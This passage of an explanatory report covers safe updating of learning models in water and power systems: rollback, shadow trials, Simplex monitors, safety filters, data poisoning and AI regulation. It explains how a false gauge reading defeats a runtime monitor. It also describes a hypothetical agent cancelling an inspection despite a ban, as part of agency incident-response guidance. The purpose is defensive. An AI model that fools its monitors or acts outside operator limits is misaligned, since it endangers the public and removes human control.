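| Every version approved so far | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| None (no updates allowed) | 0.788 | 0.697 |

Comparing each update only with the last version allowed the steady decline. Comparing it only with the original prevented that decline, but in the second simulation the developer could lose most of the earlier gains and still pass. Comparing it with every approved version, under stricter statistical limits, worked in both cases.

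This policy is slower to approve good updates. In a third simulation, where every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 0.753 under the strict policy and 0.771 when developers compared each proposal only with the last version. Feng and colleagues conclude that their strict policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

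### How a reference set ages

Test cases are useful only while they match the plant's current operation. Suppose the utility installs stronger pumps and normal pressure rises from 5 bar to 6. Version 13 correctly learns the change but then fails tests that use old recordings, in which 5 bar is normal, while version 12 passes them even though it now raises false alarms every day.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual methods for limiting the build-up of errors work only if the distribution of the data stays the same. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, for example, the strict policy had an average sensitivity of 0.687 when the relative merits of the models kept changing, compared with 0.712 for a model that never changed.

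Repeated use also makes a reference set less reliable. If engineers try 20 candidates that each detect 95% of bursts and keep the one that scores best on the same 300 cases, that candidate will look about two percentage points better than it is, assuming the candidates' mistakes are independent. Setting some cases aside for the final decision reduces this problem.

The utility can add recent cases each year and report the scores on old and new cases separately. New cases need independent confirmation, such as a crew's report from the excavation, because their readings come from the same sensors as the training data. Engineers should also run the original and the other approved versions on the new cases to keep the comparison fair. They should remove an old case only if they can explain why it no longer applies, because it may be the only example of a rare winter fault.

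### Running without acting

In shadow running, the candidate model receives live readings and logs its predictions, but staff don't see them and nothing acts on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model being tested used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for an obstruction. On a held-out fifth of the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. On 523 kidneys from patients seen between August and December 2020, it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

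The researchers first suspected differences between the two patient groups, because the new patients were younger and more of them had obstructions on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC to no more than 0.57. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. After retraining on both sets, the model achieved 0.91 in a second silent trial. The 0.91 is stronger evidence than the 0.85, because the researchers had used the first trial's patients to find the fault. Even then, the model flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys.

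A reference set of old images would not have revealed the problem, because those images were all in the old format. Shadow running catches this kind of mismatch between stored and live data, as well as late or missing inputs. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI agents that act in the physical world. It reports that isolated tests found 60% of the faults detected before activation and shadow running found the other 40%, including a type of instability that appeared only under live timing.

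A shadow run has to last until the outcomes are known. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a case in which researchers used a model to list 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within 12 months. They had to wait the full year to learn that 22 of them had used homelessness services. Hospitals often run shorter trials. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence to predict clinical deterioration in adult hospitals* found that silent evaluations lasted between two weeks and ten months and averaged 4.4 months.

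During the burst detector's shadow run, crews respond only to version 12's alarms, so the utility also has to send them to a random sample of the pipes that only version 13 flags to check whether those alarms are correct. Agreement between the versions is weak evidence that both are right, because a faulty sensor can cause the same error in both. Unlike a trial with a holdout group, shadow running doesn't show how staff would respond to the new alarms.

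### Releasing to one district

In a staged release, or canary release, the new version acts in a small part of the system first. This can reveal effects that appear only once people respond to it, such as crews receiving more alarms than they can investigate. But with 60 bursts a year across ten similar districts, one district averages half a burst a month. A one-month trial there has a 61% chance of including no bursts, so it mainly tests for false alarms. It is also too short to show a slow feedback loop.

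The choice of district also matters. A missed burst may do least damage in a new suburb, but results from modern pipes there are weak evidence of how version 13 will perform on old cast iron. Limiting what the updated model can do provides some protection while the release continues.

Sadeghian and colleagues examined whether such caution is worthwhile. Their process sent 20% of cases to a retrained model, then all of them, with the old version kept ready. They compared the models only on cases where exactly one was right, using the score

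(wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

The new version needed a score of at least 1 to pass. Nine wins and four losses, for example, give a score of 1.39. A version that is no better than the old one still has about a 16% chance of passing.

They ran the process on eight real data streams, including electricity and weather records, and five made by adding artificial changes to real ones. They counted correct predictions and subtracted penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, removing the staged test, which also removed rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams and worsened it on one. On the stream with subtle corruption, the full process rolled back an average of nine times per run but still made about 26,000 fewer correct predictions, out of roughly 540,000, than a simpler method that retrained after every drift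 alarm and released the updated model immediately.

The staged test had rejected many updates that would have helped, and the process also trained on fewer labelled records. The process did better when retraining was penalised heavily. On four streams, it beat frequent retraining, retraining on every alarm and never retraining, once the penalty for one retraining equalled that for about 40 to 240 wrong predictions, depending on the stream. At very high penalties, never retraining was best.

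The study counts every wrong prediction equally, so it doesn't settle the question for a utility, where one missed burst may do more harm than 1,000 false alarms. It does show that testing has a drawback, because the old model stays in service while the test runs. If quarantine, shadow running and the one-district trial each take four weeks, even the newest training data will be 12 weeks old at full release. When conditions change faster than that, the update may be out of date before it takes effect.

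### Going back to an earlier version

Switching models is technically simple. *TensorFlow-Serving* (2017) describes software that could return to an older version on request and stay there until engineers had a safe replacement. But restoring the model alone may not be enough. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration together, including the steps that prepare the data. If version 13 takes pressure in kilopascals and version 12 takes it in bar, restoring only the model would leave version 12 receiving readings 100 times too large.

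The previous version may also be corrupted. If an attacker has shifted the readings slightly before every update, version 12 will be only a little less corrupted than version 13. The utility therefore needs to keep much older versions, along with the data each was trained on. CISA advises operators to define a known good state in advance, so that they can tell when to restore from a backup.

Retraining too soon after a rollback could repeat the mistake, but a long pause leaves the model unable to adapt. Sadeghian and colleagues tested this with a burst of corrupted data followed shortly by a genuine change. In all 30 runs, a fixed pause of 5,000 records was still blocking retraining when the change arrived, while a pause that ended once the data looked clean was over in time. Accuracy was 67.0% with the cleanliness-based pause and 62.5% with the fixed one. The researchers designed this data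 stream after an earlier one failed to produce the situation, so the result shows that a cleanliness-based pause can help, but not how often it would.

### What rollback cannot undo

Sadeghian and colleagues also warn that rolling back an update can restore the known weaknesses it was meant to fix. If version 12 had stopped recognizing leaks in plastic pipes, returning to it brings that problem back.

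The false readings also remain in the historian, and the model will learn from them again at the next retraining unless engineers mark or remove them. Engineers will also need to check any other model trained on version 13's output.

Staff may have changed their habits by the time version 12 is restored. If version 13 raised false alarms every night for a month, operators may keep dismissing alarms after the rollback. If version 13 instead worked well for years before failing, they may have lost the skill to manage without it, a risk that CISA associates with heavy reliance on AI.

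Rollback can't reverse what people have already done. A crew may have replaced a sound main because version 13 flagged it, or left a leaking one in the ground because no alarm sounded. Those decisions also affect later training data. If each work order records the version that prompted it, analysts can at least find the replaced mains and correct for them. To find the leaks that version 13 missed, the utility would have to run version 12 on the stored readings and inspect the places it flags.

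## Limiting what an updated model can do

A model can learn something false from an update that passes every test, and rolling back the update can't undo physical damage such as a flood. An operator can therefore also limit what the model can do to the plant, whatever it has learned. Bounds on parameters, such as those on the Space Launch System's gain, build this limit into the learning rule. Other safeguards are outside the model and act mainly on its commands.

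### The Simplex arrangement

In a Simplex architecture, an adaptive controller proposes commands, and a monitor checks whether the plant could still return to a safe state after carrying them out. If not, the monitor switches control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the design for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while it was running. Adaptive controllers raise the same problem because each update effectively puts a new controller into operation.

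The fallback controller can be much less capable than the adaptive one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A water utility's adaptive controller might plan pumping around electricity prices and expected demand, while the fallback controller only keeps the tank between two levels. Engineers then verify the monitor and the fallback controller, which stay the same across updates, instead of a neural network that keeps changing.

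### How late a monitor can act

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and overflows at 4 metres. Its pump delivers at most 10 cubic metres a minute, which raises the level by 0.1 metres a minute. The inlet valve takes 3 minutes to close, because closing it faster could send a pressure surge through the pipes. The monitor checks the level once a minute, and the gauge may be wrong by 0.05 metres. The latest level at which the monitor must start closing the valve is

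overflow level − rise per minute × (closing time + checking interval) − gauge error

which is 4 − 0.1 × (3 + 1) − 0.05, or 3.55 metres. This is a cautious figure, because it assumes full flow until the valve has closed and no demand from the town. If the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, the limit rises to 3.70 metres.

The calculation uses the pump's maximum output, not the adaptive model's forecast, so a poisoned forecast can't change the limit. But a change to the plant can make the limit wrong. If the utility adds a second pump that doubles the maximum inflow, the limit should fall to 3.15 metres, and a monitor still set to 3.55 metres could let 40 cubic metres spill. The monitor is in effect a locked model of the plant, so engineers have to revise it whenever they change the equipment.

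Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional design, the fallback controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead describes a monitor that returns control once the system is safe and stable. For the tank, control should return at a level well below 3.55 metres, perhaps 3.2, because otherwise the two controllers could alternate every few minutes.

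Phan and colleagues also retrain the neural controller while the plant runs, to make it safer. But if a broken gauge caused the takeover, retraining would teach the controller to avoid a good command.

Some fallback controllers are too complex to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks made during operation can replace that verification. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general idea of keeping the most recently computed safe course of action ready so that the system can return to it at any time.

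### Safety filters and rate limits

Simplex switches controllers outright, whereas a safety filter adjusts the command. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) changes a potentially unsafe command as little as necessary to keep the system safe. For the tank, a simple filter could limit the inflow, in cubic metres a minute, to

100 × (3.95 − level) / 4

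Here 100 is the floor area, 3.95 is the overflow level minus the gauge error, and 4 is the number of minutes for checking and closing. At 3.75 metres, the limit is 5 cubic metres a minute. The filter lets through a command of 4 from the adaptive controller and reduces a command of 8 to 5. A Simplex monitor would have started closing the valve at 3.55 metres.

The filter reduces performance less but relies more on its own predictions. In simulated robot tasks, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no safety violations and no loss of reward with a valid filter. An approximate filter reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

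A filter also affects what the model learns. If the controller outputs a command for 8 cubic metres a minute and the filter reduces it to 5, the data historian has to record the 5. A model trained on the 8 would learn that a given flow fills the tank more slowly than it does.

A rate limit caps how far each update can move a parameter or the model's output. Suppose a utility allows each weekly update to change its demand forecast by at most 1%. A single bad batch then does little harm. But a persistent fault could still raise the forecast by 68% in a year, so the utility also needs to limit the total change from a version it has fully tested. The weekly limit also slows valid corrections. After a lasting 10% fall in demand, the forecast would take about 11 weeks to adjust.

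Limiting only a model's parameters gives weaker protection than also limiting its output. If a forecast is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs that all equal 1, raising every weight by 0.01 raises the forecast by 10.

### A year of simulated roof tanks

*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a safeguard of this kind on simulated roof tanks for 20 buildings over a year, using demand data based on real measurements. A neural network scheduled the pumps to reduce energy costs and carbon emissions. A cautious controller was designed to keep each tank half full without drawing too much power at once. A risk score combined deviations from the cautious controller's two aims, and the safeguard kept the network's total risk within 40% or 80% of what the cautious controller would have incurred.

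The safeguard simulates the cautious controller alongside the real tank and holds back more of the risk allowance as the simulated and real water levels diverge. If it checked only the current hour's risk, the tank could reach a level from which every possible command breaks the limit an hour later. Always averaging the two controllers' commands is also inadequate, because a bad enough command from the network can still cause harm.

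The researchers repeated the test with large random changes to demand. The table shows average energy costs and the worst risk ratio. A lower ratio is safer.

| Controller | Cost | Worst risk ratio | Cost, altered demand | Worst risk ratio, altered demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $7,344 | 2.04 | $7,610 | 4.09 |
| Network alone | $6,169 | 6.17 | $6,516 | 11.00 |
| Network, 40% limit | $6,872 | 2.76 | $6,901 | 4.36 |
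| Network, 80% limit | $6,690 | 3.40 | $6,798 | 5.68 |

The safeguarded network never broke its limit. The network alone often broke it, and a partly trained version broke it more often. With ordinary demand, the safeguarded versions kept 40% and 56% of the network's cost savings. Yang and colleagues also prove that the limit holds however bad the network's commands are, which is the guarantee an operator needs after a harmful update.

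The guarantee is only that the total risk won't greatly exceed the cautious controller's, so a tank could still run low. The risk ratios are also hard to interpret. The cautious controller should score 1 by the published definition but doesn't, so the table must use some other baseline. The tests didn't include any falsified level readings.

Adding a safety filter had smaller drawbacks in a one-month simulation of heating a Swiss bedroom. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) added the filter to a controller that sometimes failed to adjust its energy use when the grid operator asked. With the filter, the controller met every request, but its electricity cost rose by 7% and its deviations from a comfortable temperature rose by 3%.

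Results on real equipment were less reassuring. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, built four copies of a home's electrical system, with batteries, solar panels and simulated car charging. One controller, behind a safety layer with a fallback policy, was still learning by trial and error during the test. Its costs were 25.5% higher than those of the other methods, and it exceeded the grid limit by 593.9 watt-hours, compared with 27.1 for a decision tree prepared in advance. Ruddick and colleagues found the safety layer useful but error-prone, and its protection depended on an accurate description of the system's limits.

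Sometimes a safeguard has no safe command available. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, simulated line failures on a small grid. A shield that rejected dangerous commands extended a learned controller's average survival from 50 steps to 158 out of 200, but the peak load on the lines still averaged 114% of the limit. The shield replaced each rejected command with no action, which doesn't relieve a line that is already overloaded. The paper is an unfinished draft, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

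### Monitors that trust a false reading

The tank's limit of 3.55 metres allows for a gauge error of 5 centimetres. If the gauge reads half a metre low, the monitor starts closing the valve at a true level of 4.05 metres, when the tank is already overflowing. If the gauge sticks at 3 metres, the monitor never acts. The false level readings in the simulated SWaT attacks would also have misled a Simplex monitor or safety filter that used the same sensor.

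A false high reading is also dangerous because it makes the monitor keep the valve shut. At a demand of 5 cubic metres a minute, a tank holding 300 cubic metres would then be empty in an hour, so an intruder could use the safeguard to cut off the supply.

One remedy is to limit how long the monitor relies on a single gauge. The water takes at least five and a half minutes to rise from a confirmed level of 3 metres to 3.55 metres. After that time, the monitor should close the valve unless a separate instrument, such as a pressure gauge at the base of the tank, shows that there is still room. If the two instruments disagree, the monitor can call an operator and use the higher reading to prevent an overflow and the lower one to prevent the tank from running dry.

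### Independent hard-wired protection

The monitor and the fallback controller are usually software, which can fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex guarantees safety only if both run correctly in every control cycle, and that an operating-system fault can crash either.

A float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply avoids this dependence. When the water lifts the float, the switch cuts the power without using the network, the level gauge or any software. Retraining can't change its setting, and neither can an intruder who has only network access. If the pump stops within 30 seconds, the water rises another 5 centimetres, so the switch can be set at 3.9 metres and still let the monitor act first. The switch is a last resort because stopping the pump abruptly may strain the pipes.

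If the monitor and the switch each fail on one in 100 dangerous rises, and their failures are independent, both fail on one in 10,000. If they depend on the same gauge, both could fail on as many as one in 100. The switch also needs regular testing, because it may not work when needed, as happened at Buncefield.

Limits on commands don't help when the harm comes from a missing alarm. If a pipe-burst detector has learned to treat low pressure as normal, it stays silent during a burst, and there is no command for a filter to block. A utility can run a fixed low-pressure alarm alongside the adaptive detector. The fixed alarm will miss small leaks, but updates to the model can't change its threshold.

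### The December 2025 guidance

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved in the decision. For example, a maintenance model can have read-only access to plant data and send its recommendations through the plant's usual process for approving changes. If the model has learned something false and makes a bad recommendation, an engineer can reject it.

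The guidance warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates control logic, it recommends adding points where a person must intervene, based on safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state. A water utility might require an operator's approval before the controller plans a tank level above 3.4 metres. An operator has time to respond when a tank takes minutes to fill, but not when a grid disturbance develops in seconds.

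Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the model performs too poorly. The guidance does not specify figures, so operators must choose their own. A utility could revert when its forecasts are off by more than 10% for three days, or when the monitor has intervened twice in a week. Thresholds based only on forecast errors can miss slow poisoning, which keeps those errors small.

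The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the OT network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. Where data must pass to the business network, they recommend one-way transfer. An intruder who takes over a model there can't use that connection to send commands to the pumps. But false sensor readings still leave with the real ones, so one-way transfer doesn't prevent data poisoning. Updated models also need a separate, controlled route into the plant.

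The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because the models can produce plausible but false information. More capable models may make such errors less often, but a safety function has to fail in predictable ways, and a float switch is much easier to analyse than a language model.

### Whether people can take over

The guidance holds people ultimately responsible for safety and advises operators to plan how staff will bypass or replace a failed AI system. Staff should practise checking the system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses. But the more reliable the automation is, the less practice staff get working without it.

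*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 696 industrial practitioners by SANS, a security training organisation. Only 15% said their critical processes could continue safely under manual control for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Another 34% said they were partially capable of this, and 40% did not know.

SANS also surveyed security chiefs. All of them expected their plants to keep running if an attacker compromised their entire IT system, although 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. This group was smaller and answered a different question, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The chiefs' confidence doesn't seem to be based on much practice by the people who would do the work, since only 58% of the organisations' OT exercises required plant managers and front-line engineers and operators to take part. Among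 the practitioners, 68% said losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational risk.

The survey question behind the 15% figure assumed the loss of central control, whereas a plant that switches off its adaptive model may still have conventional automation. The figure therefore doesn't measure how plants would cope without an adaptive model. It is more relevant when an intruder has compromised both the model and the conventional automation, or when the plant has stopped maintaining its older controls. In an earlier survey, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. Such a plan may cover much less than 48 hours of manual operation, so the two results don't show a decline.

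Among organisations that tested their resilience plans at least once a year and had fully included OT in their recovery planning, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Both figures are self-assessments, and organisations that test regularly may also have more money and staff.

A utility can run the tank on its fallback controller for a few hours each month, and by hand for a few more. This keeps staff in practice and can show whether the fallback controller still suits the plant. It also produces records that the adaptive controller has not influenced, much like a small holdout group. However, if the utility always chooses quiet nights, staff will not have practised for a heatwave and the records will not cover one.

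## Rules for models that change after approval

Operators can ignore all of these safeguards unless a rule requires them. Such a rule is hard to write because regulators usually approve a product by examining one version of it. If a water utility's burst detector learns every week and each review takes three months, the detector will change about 13 times while reviewers examine a single update.

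A regulator can forbid models from learning in service, review every update, or approve a range of changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. The European Union and the US medical-device regulator both allow changes to be approved in advance, while aviation authorities have mostly kept to models that stay fixed in service.

### Which infrastructure models the EU AI Act covers

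The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in six kinds of infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, give water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, but exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. The high-risk rules may therefore not apply to software sold only for detecting cyber intrusions, even though they would apply if the same software were sold for detecting burst pipes.

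The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that schedules pumps to save electricity is probably a safety component if its mistakes could leave a hospital without water, but the supplier could argue otherwise if a fallback controller and a float switch would prevent any danger. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of high-risk systems, but the list is not exhaustive.

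The amendment also postponed the high-risk requirements. For the infrastructure uses, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, so as of December 2026 no supplier of a burst detector or grid controller has to meet them. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Many older systems will stay exempt after those dates. A system already in service comes under the requirements only if its design changes significantly. A supplier that installs one unit in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those of a city-run waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

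The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. If it does, a detector retrained weekly could lose its exemption within days. If it doesn't, the detector could keep learning from live data indefinitely without having to meet the Act's requirements on poisoning.

### What the Act requires of a model that learns

Before selling or installing a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. Providers of infrastructure systems do this themselves, and among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. For a utility's burst detector, "approval" therefore means the provider has declared that the detector complies, though authorities can investigate later.

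Several requirements concern feedback.

| Defect | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative or incorrect records | Training data must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors |
| Faults in sensors or equipment | The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults |
| Feedback loops | Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs |
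| Data poisoning | Where appropriate, developers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data |

These requirements set no numerical limits, and their wording on feedback loops may be too narrow. When a crew replaces a pump that a model correctly flagged, the resulting record can mislead the next version of the model. Yet a provider could argue that the model's output was not "biased", because it was accurate.

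The Act also determines when a changed system needs a new assessment. Under *Recital 128*, published in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, a system counts as new if a change, such as a new software architecture, may affect its compliance, or if its intended purpose changes. *Article 43.4*, as reproduced on the compliance site myctrl.tools, makes an exception for systems that keep learning. It covers changes "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and described in the technical documentation.

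Suppose a provider's documentation allows weekly retraining on the past year's pressure readings. The detector's alarm threshold may be set at any pressure drop between 0.3 and 0.8 bar, and each version must catch 95% of the bursts in a reference set. Replacing the detector's regression model with a neural network would probably require a new assessment, but moving its threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 bar would not. Even if an attacker had caused that move by altering readings slightly each week, the update would not trigger a new assessment, because the threshold would still be within the approved range. The provider would have a duty to guard against poisoning, but the protection offered by the exception itself would depend on the approved range and tests.

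CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European research centre on regulation, is also about how far a model can change before it needs a new assessment. The question matters to operators because a utility that substantially modifies a purchased high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The July 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help in such cases by supplying technical documentation, explaining known failure modes and giving access for testing. Without that help, a utility could have trouble establishing what its retraining had changed.

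After a system is in service, its provider must monitor it and report serious incidents. One reason, according to the recital on monitoring reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is the risk from systems that continue to learn. Reportable incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. If a detector has learned to ignore bursts, its provider may therefore not have to report the problem until a burst does serious damage. Monitoring could reveal the problem sooner, but providers will have some freedom in how they monitor. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

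### Change plans for medical devices

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. Any other change still requires a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

FDA's guidance, which it finalised for AI devices in December 2024, recommends three parts:

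- A description of the planned changes, which should be specific enough to test. It states whether updates are automatic or manual and whether they apply to every device or only to some sites.
- A protocol for making them, covering how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. If an update fails a test, the manufacturer should not release it.
- An impact assessment, which compares the changed device with the original, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and considers their combined effect.

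For example, the manufacturer of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it on records from additional hospitals. The manufacturer's protocol would specify how doctors confirm each case of sepsis, which patients to reserve for testing and what accuracy the new version must reach. These rules can catch wrong labels and unrepresentative data. They are less reliable when treatment changes the outcomes, because a good update might then fail to meet a fixed AUROC threshold.

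The law also prevents small declines under one manufacturer's plan from lowering the standard for the next manufacturer's device. Manufacturers often obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, FDA must compare the new device with the version it originally cleared or approved.

By 2025 FDA had authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority had a plan. Under a plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model and release another locked version, so a device with a plan doesn't necessarily learn by itself. Many hospital risk scores never go through FDA review, either because a hospital built them for its own use or because US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions.

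### Aviation, nuclear power and the electricity grid

The EU Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze, and excludes learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service, because they need different methods of safety assurance. Neither document is binding, but a manufacturer that retrains a certified component must take the new version through the legally binding process for changes to an aircraft's design.

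The AI Act leaves this arrangement in place. Its high-risk requirements don't apply directly to certified aviation products, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules, as the European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendment. Freezing a model keeps out bad feedback in flight, but such feedback can still enter when engineers train a replacement.

A US rule that predates machine learning, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a nuclear plant change equipment described in its safety analysis without a licence amendment if the change stays within certain limits, such as not increasing the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. Staff have to evaluate a change before making it, which is difficult if nobody knows what a model will learn next month. A plant could try to show that every permitted update is safe, much as NASA's engineers checked the Space Launch System with its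 adaptive gain held at each limit. This is practical for a single gain but much harder for a neural network. In 2024, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles that advise developers to manage an AI system throughout its life but do not create new requirements.

Electricity operators in North America follow reliability standards written by NERC, an industry-funded body. These standards become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. One standard, CIP-010, requires operators of important control systems to record the software installed on them and to authorise changes. For the most critical systems, operators must also test changes before using them, where technically feasible. The tests concern cybersecurity, so a model that has learned from a miscalibrated meter could pass. The standard doesn't mention model parameters,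 and an operator might reasonably treat a retrained parameter file as data rather than new software.

Another NERC standard, TOP-010, requires transmission operators to have procedures for the quality of the data they use in real-time monitoring. These procedures address faulty measurements directly, but they are meant to give staff an accurate view of the grid, not to protect later model training. NERC's standards cover the high-voltage network and largely exclude local distribution, where rooftop solar panels and household batteries connect.

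### Incident readiness and the Carnegie proposals

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA addressed a different kind of change, in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for highly capable agents, which they call super intelligence (SI) agents. The document is voluntary, like the CISA guidance of December 2025 on operational technology. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate these agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It does not cover ordinary demand-forecasting models.

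The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Organisations should give an agent only the access it needs, build ways to stop it quickly, run drills and keep evidence. After an incident, they should verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume. They should also define near-misses (events that could foreseeably have become incidents) and score their severity. Including near-misses makes the practices broader than the EU's reporting duty, which depends on serious harm, but the practices are voluntary.

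The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by the operator, and they include unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators. They count actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions or by a deliberate backdoor as instructed, and so don't treat these as the primary cause of a control incident. Suppose a maintenance agent wrongly cancels the inspection of a pump. How the definition applies depends on the cause and on the agent's permissions:

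| What happened | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| The agent learned a false lesson and was allowed to cancel inspections | Probably not, since it broke no limit |
| The agent learned a false lesson and cancelled the inspection despite a ban | Yes, if the action was significant |
| An attacker planted an instruction to cancel inspections | Probably not, but it may be a cybersecurity incident |

The utility may need weeks to find out which of these happened, so it should keep the agent's stored memory and the original sensor readings in every case. It also has to check that memory before restarting the agent, because a false lesson can survive a restart.

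The Carnegie proposals of 3 December 2026 are broader still. Pendleton and colleagues address them to all branches of US federal and state government, businesses and non-governmental bodies, none of which has to act on them. They draw on established ways of managing the risks of new technology in critical systems. The proposals concern dependence on AI in general, so they bear on faulty feedback mainly by preserving people's ability to step in. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course, so they want resilience measures in place before AI is so deeply embedded that changes become prohibitively expensive. For instance, a utility that waits until its experienced operators have retired may no longer have anyone who can run the plant while engineers repair a corrupted model.

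### Strict review and outdated models

Supporters of strict re-approval can point out that developers often miss their own mistakes. The Toronto kidney model, for example, looked accurate until a silent trial showed that it failed on new images. An outside reviewer could insist on such a trial before any model influences care. A company that assesses its own updates may also be reluctant to delay a release it has promised to customers.

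Opponents can point to the harm that delay causes. In the first month of the French lockdown, the fixed demand model's average error was nearly twice that of the adaptive mix. A three-month review would have finished after that month, and the update might by then have been wrong. Delay matters less when conditions change slowly. At the Perth hospital, retraining four times a year was no better than retraining twice, so two reviewed updates a year might be enough for such a model, although the simulation did not include waiting time for approval.

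In simulations by Feng and colleagues, banning updates gave the best result when a developer's proposals steadily got worse, and the worst result when their quality rose and fell. Comparing each proposal with every approved version came close to the best result in both cases. This suggests that the quality of the test matters more than whether a regulator repeats the whole approval. But the simulations were of diagnostic models with reliable test data, and an infrastructure operator may have few confirmed faults to test on.

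Approving a range of changes in advance can be reasonable when outcomes arrive quickly and a bad update does limited damage, as with many demand forecasts. Full review is easier to justify for a model that controls equipment directly or whose failures are too rare to test for. In both cases, the operator should be able to return to an earlier approved version or a fallback controller without waiting for permission, because waiting would prolong the harm.

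Pendleton and colleagues argue for regulating early, but the EU postponed its high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. The exemption for older designs may also discourage the improvements that the Act is meant to bring about. A supplier that redesigns a 2027 burst detector to resist poisoning could lose the exemption and need a full conformity assessment, which it would avoid by leaving the detector unchanged.
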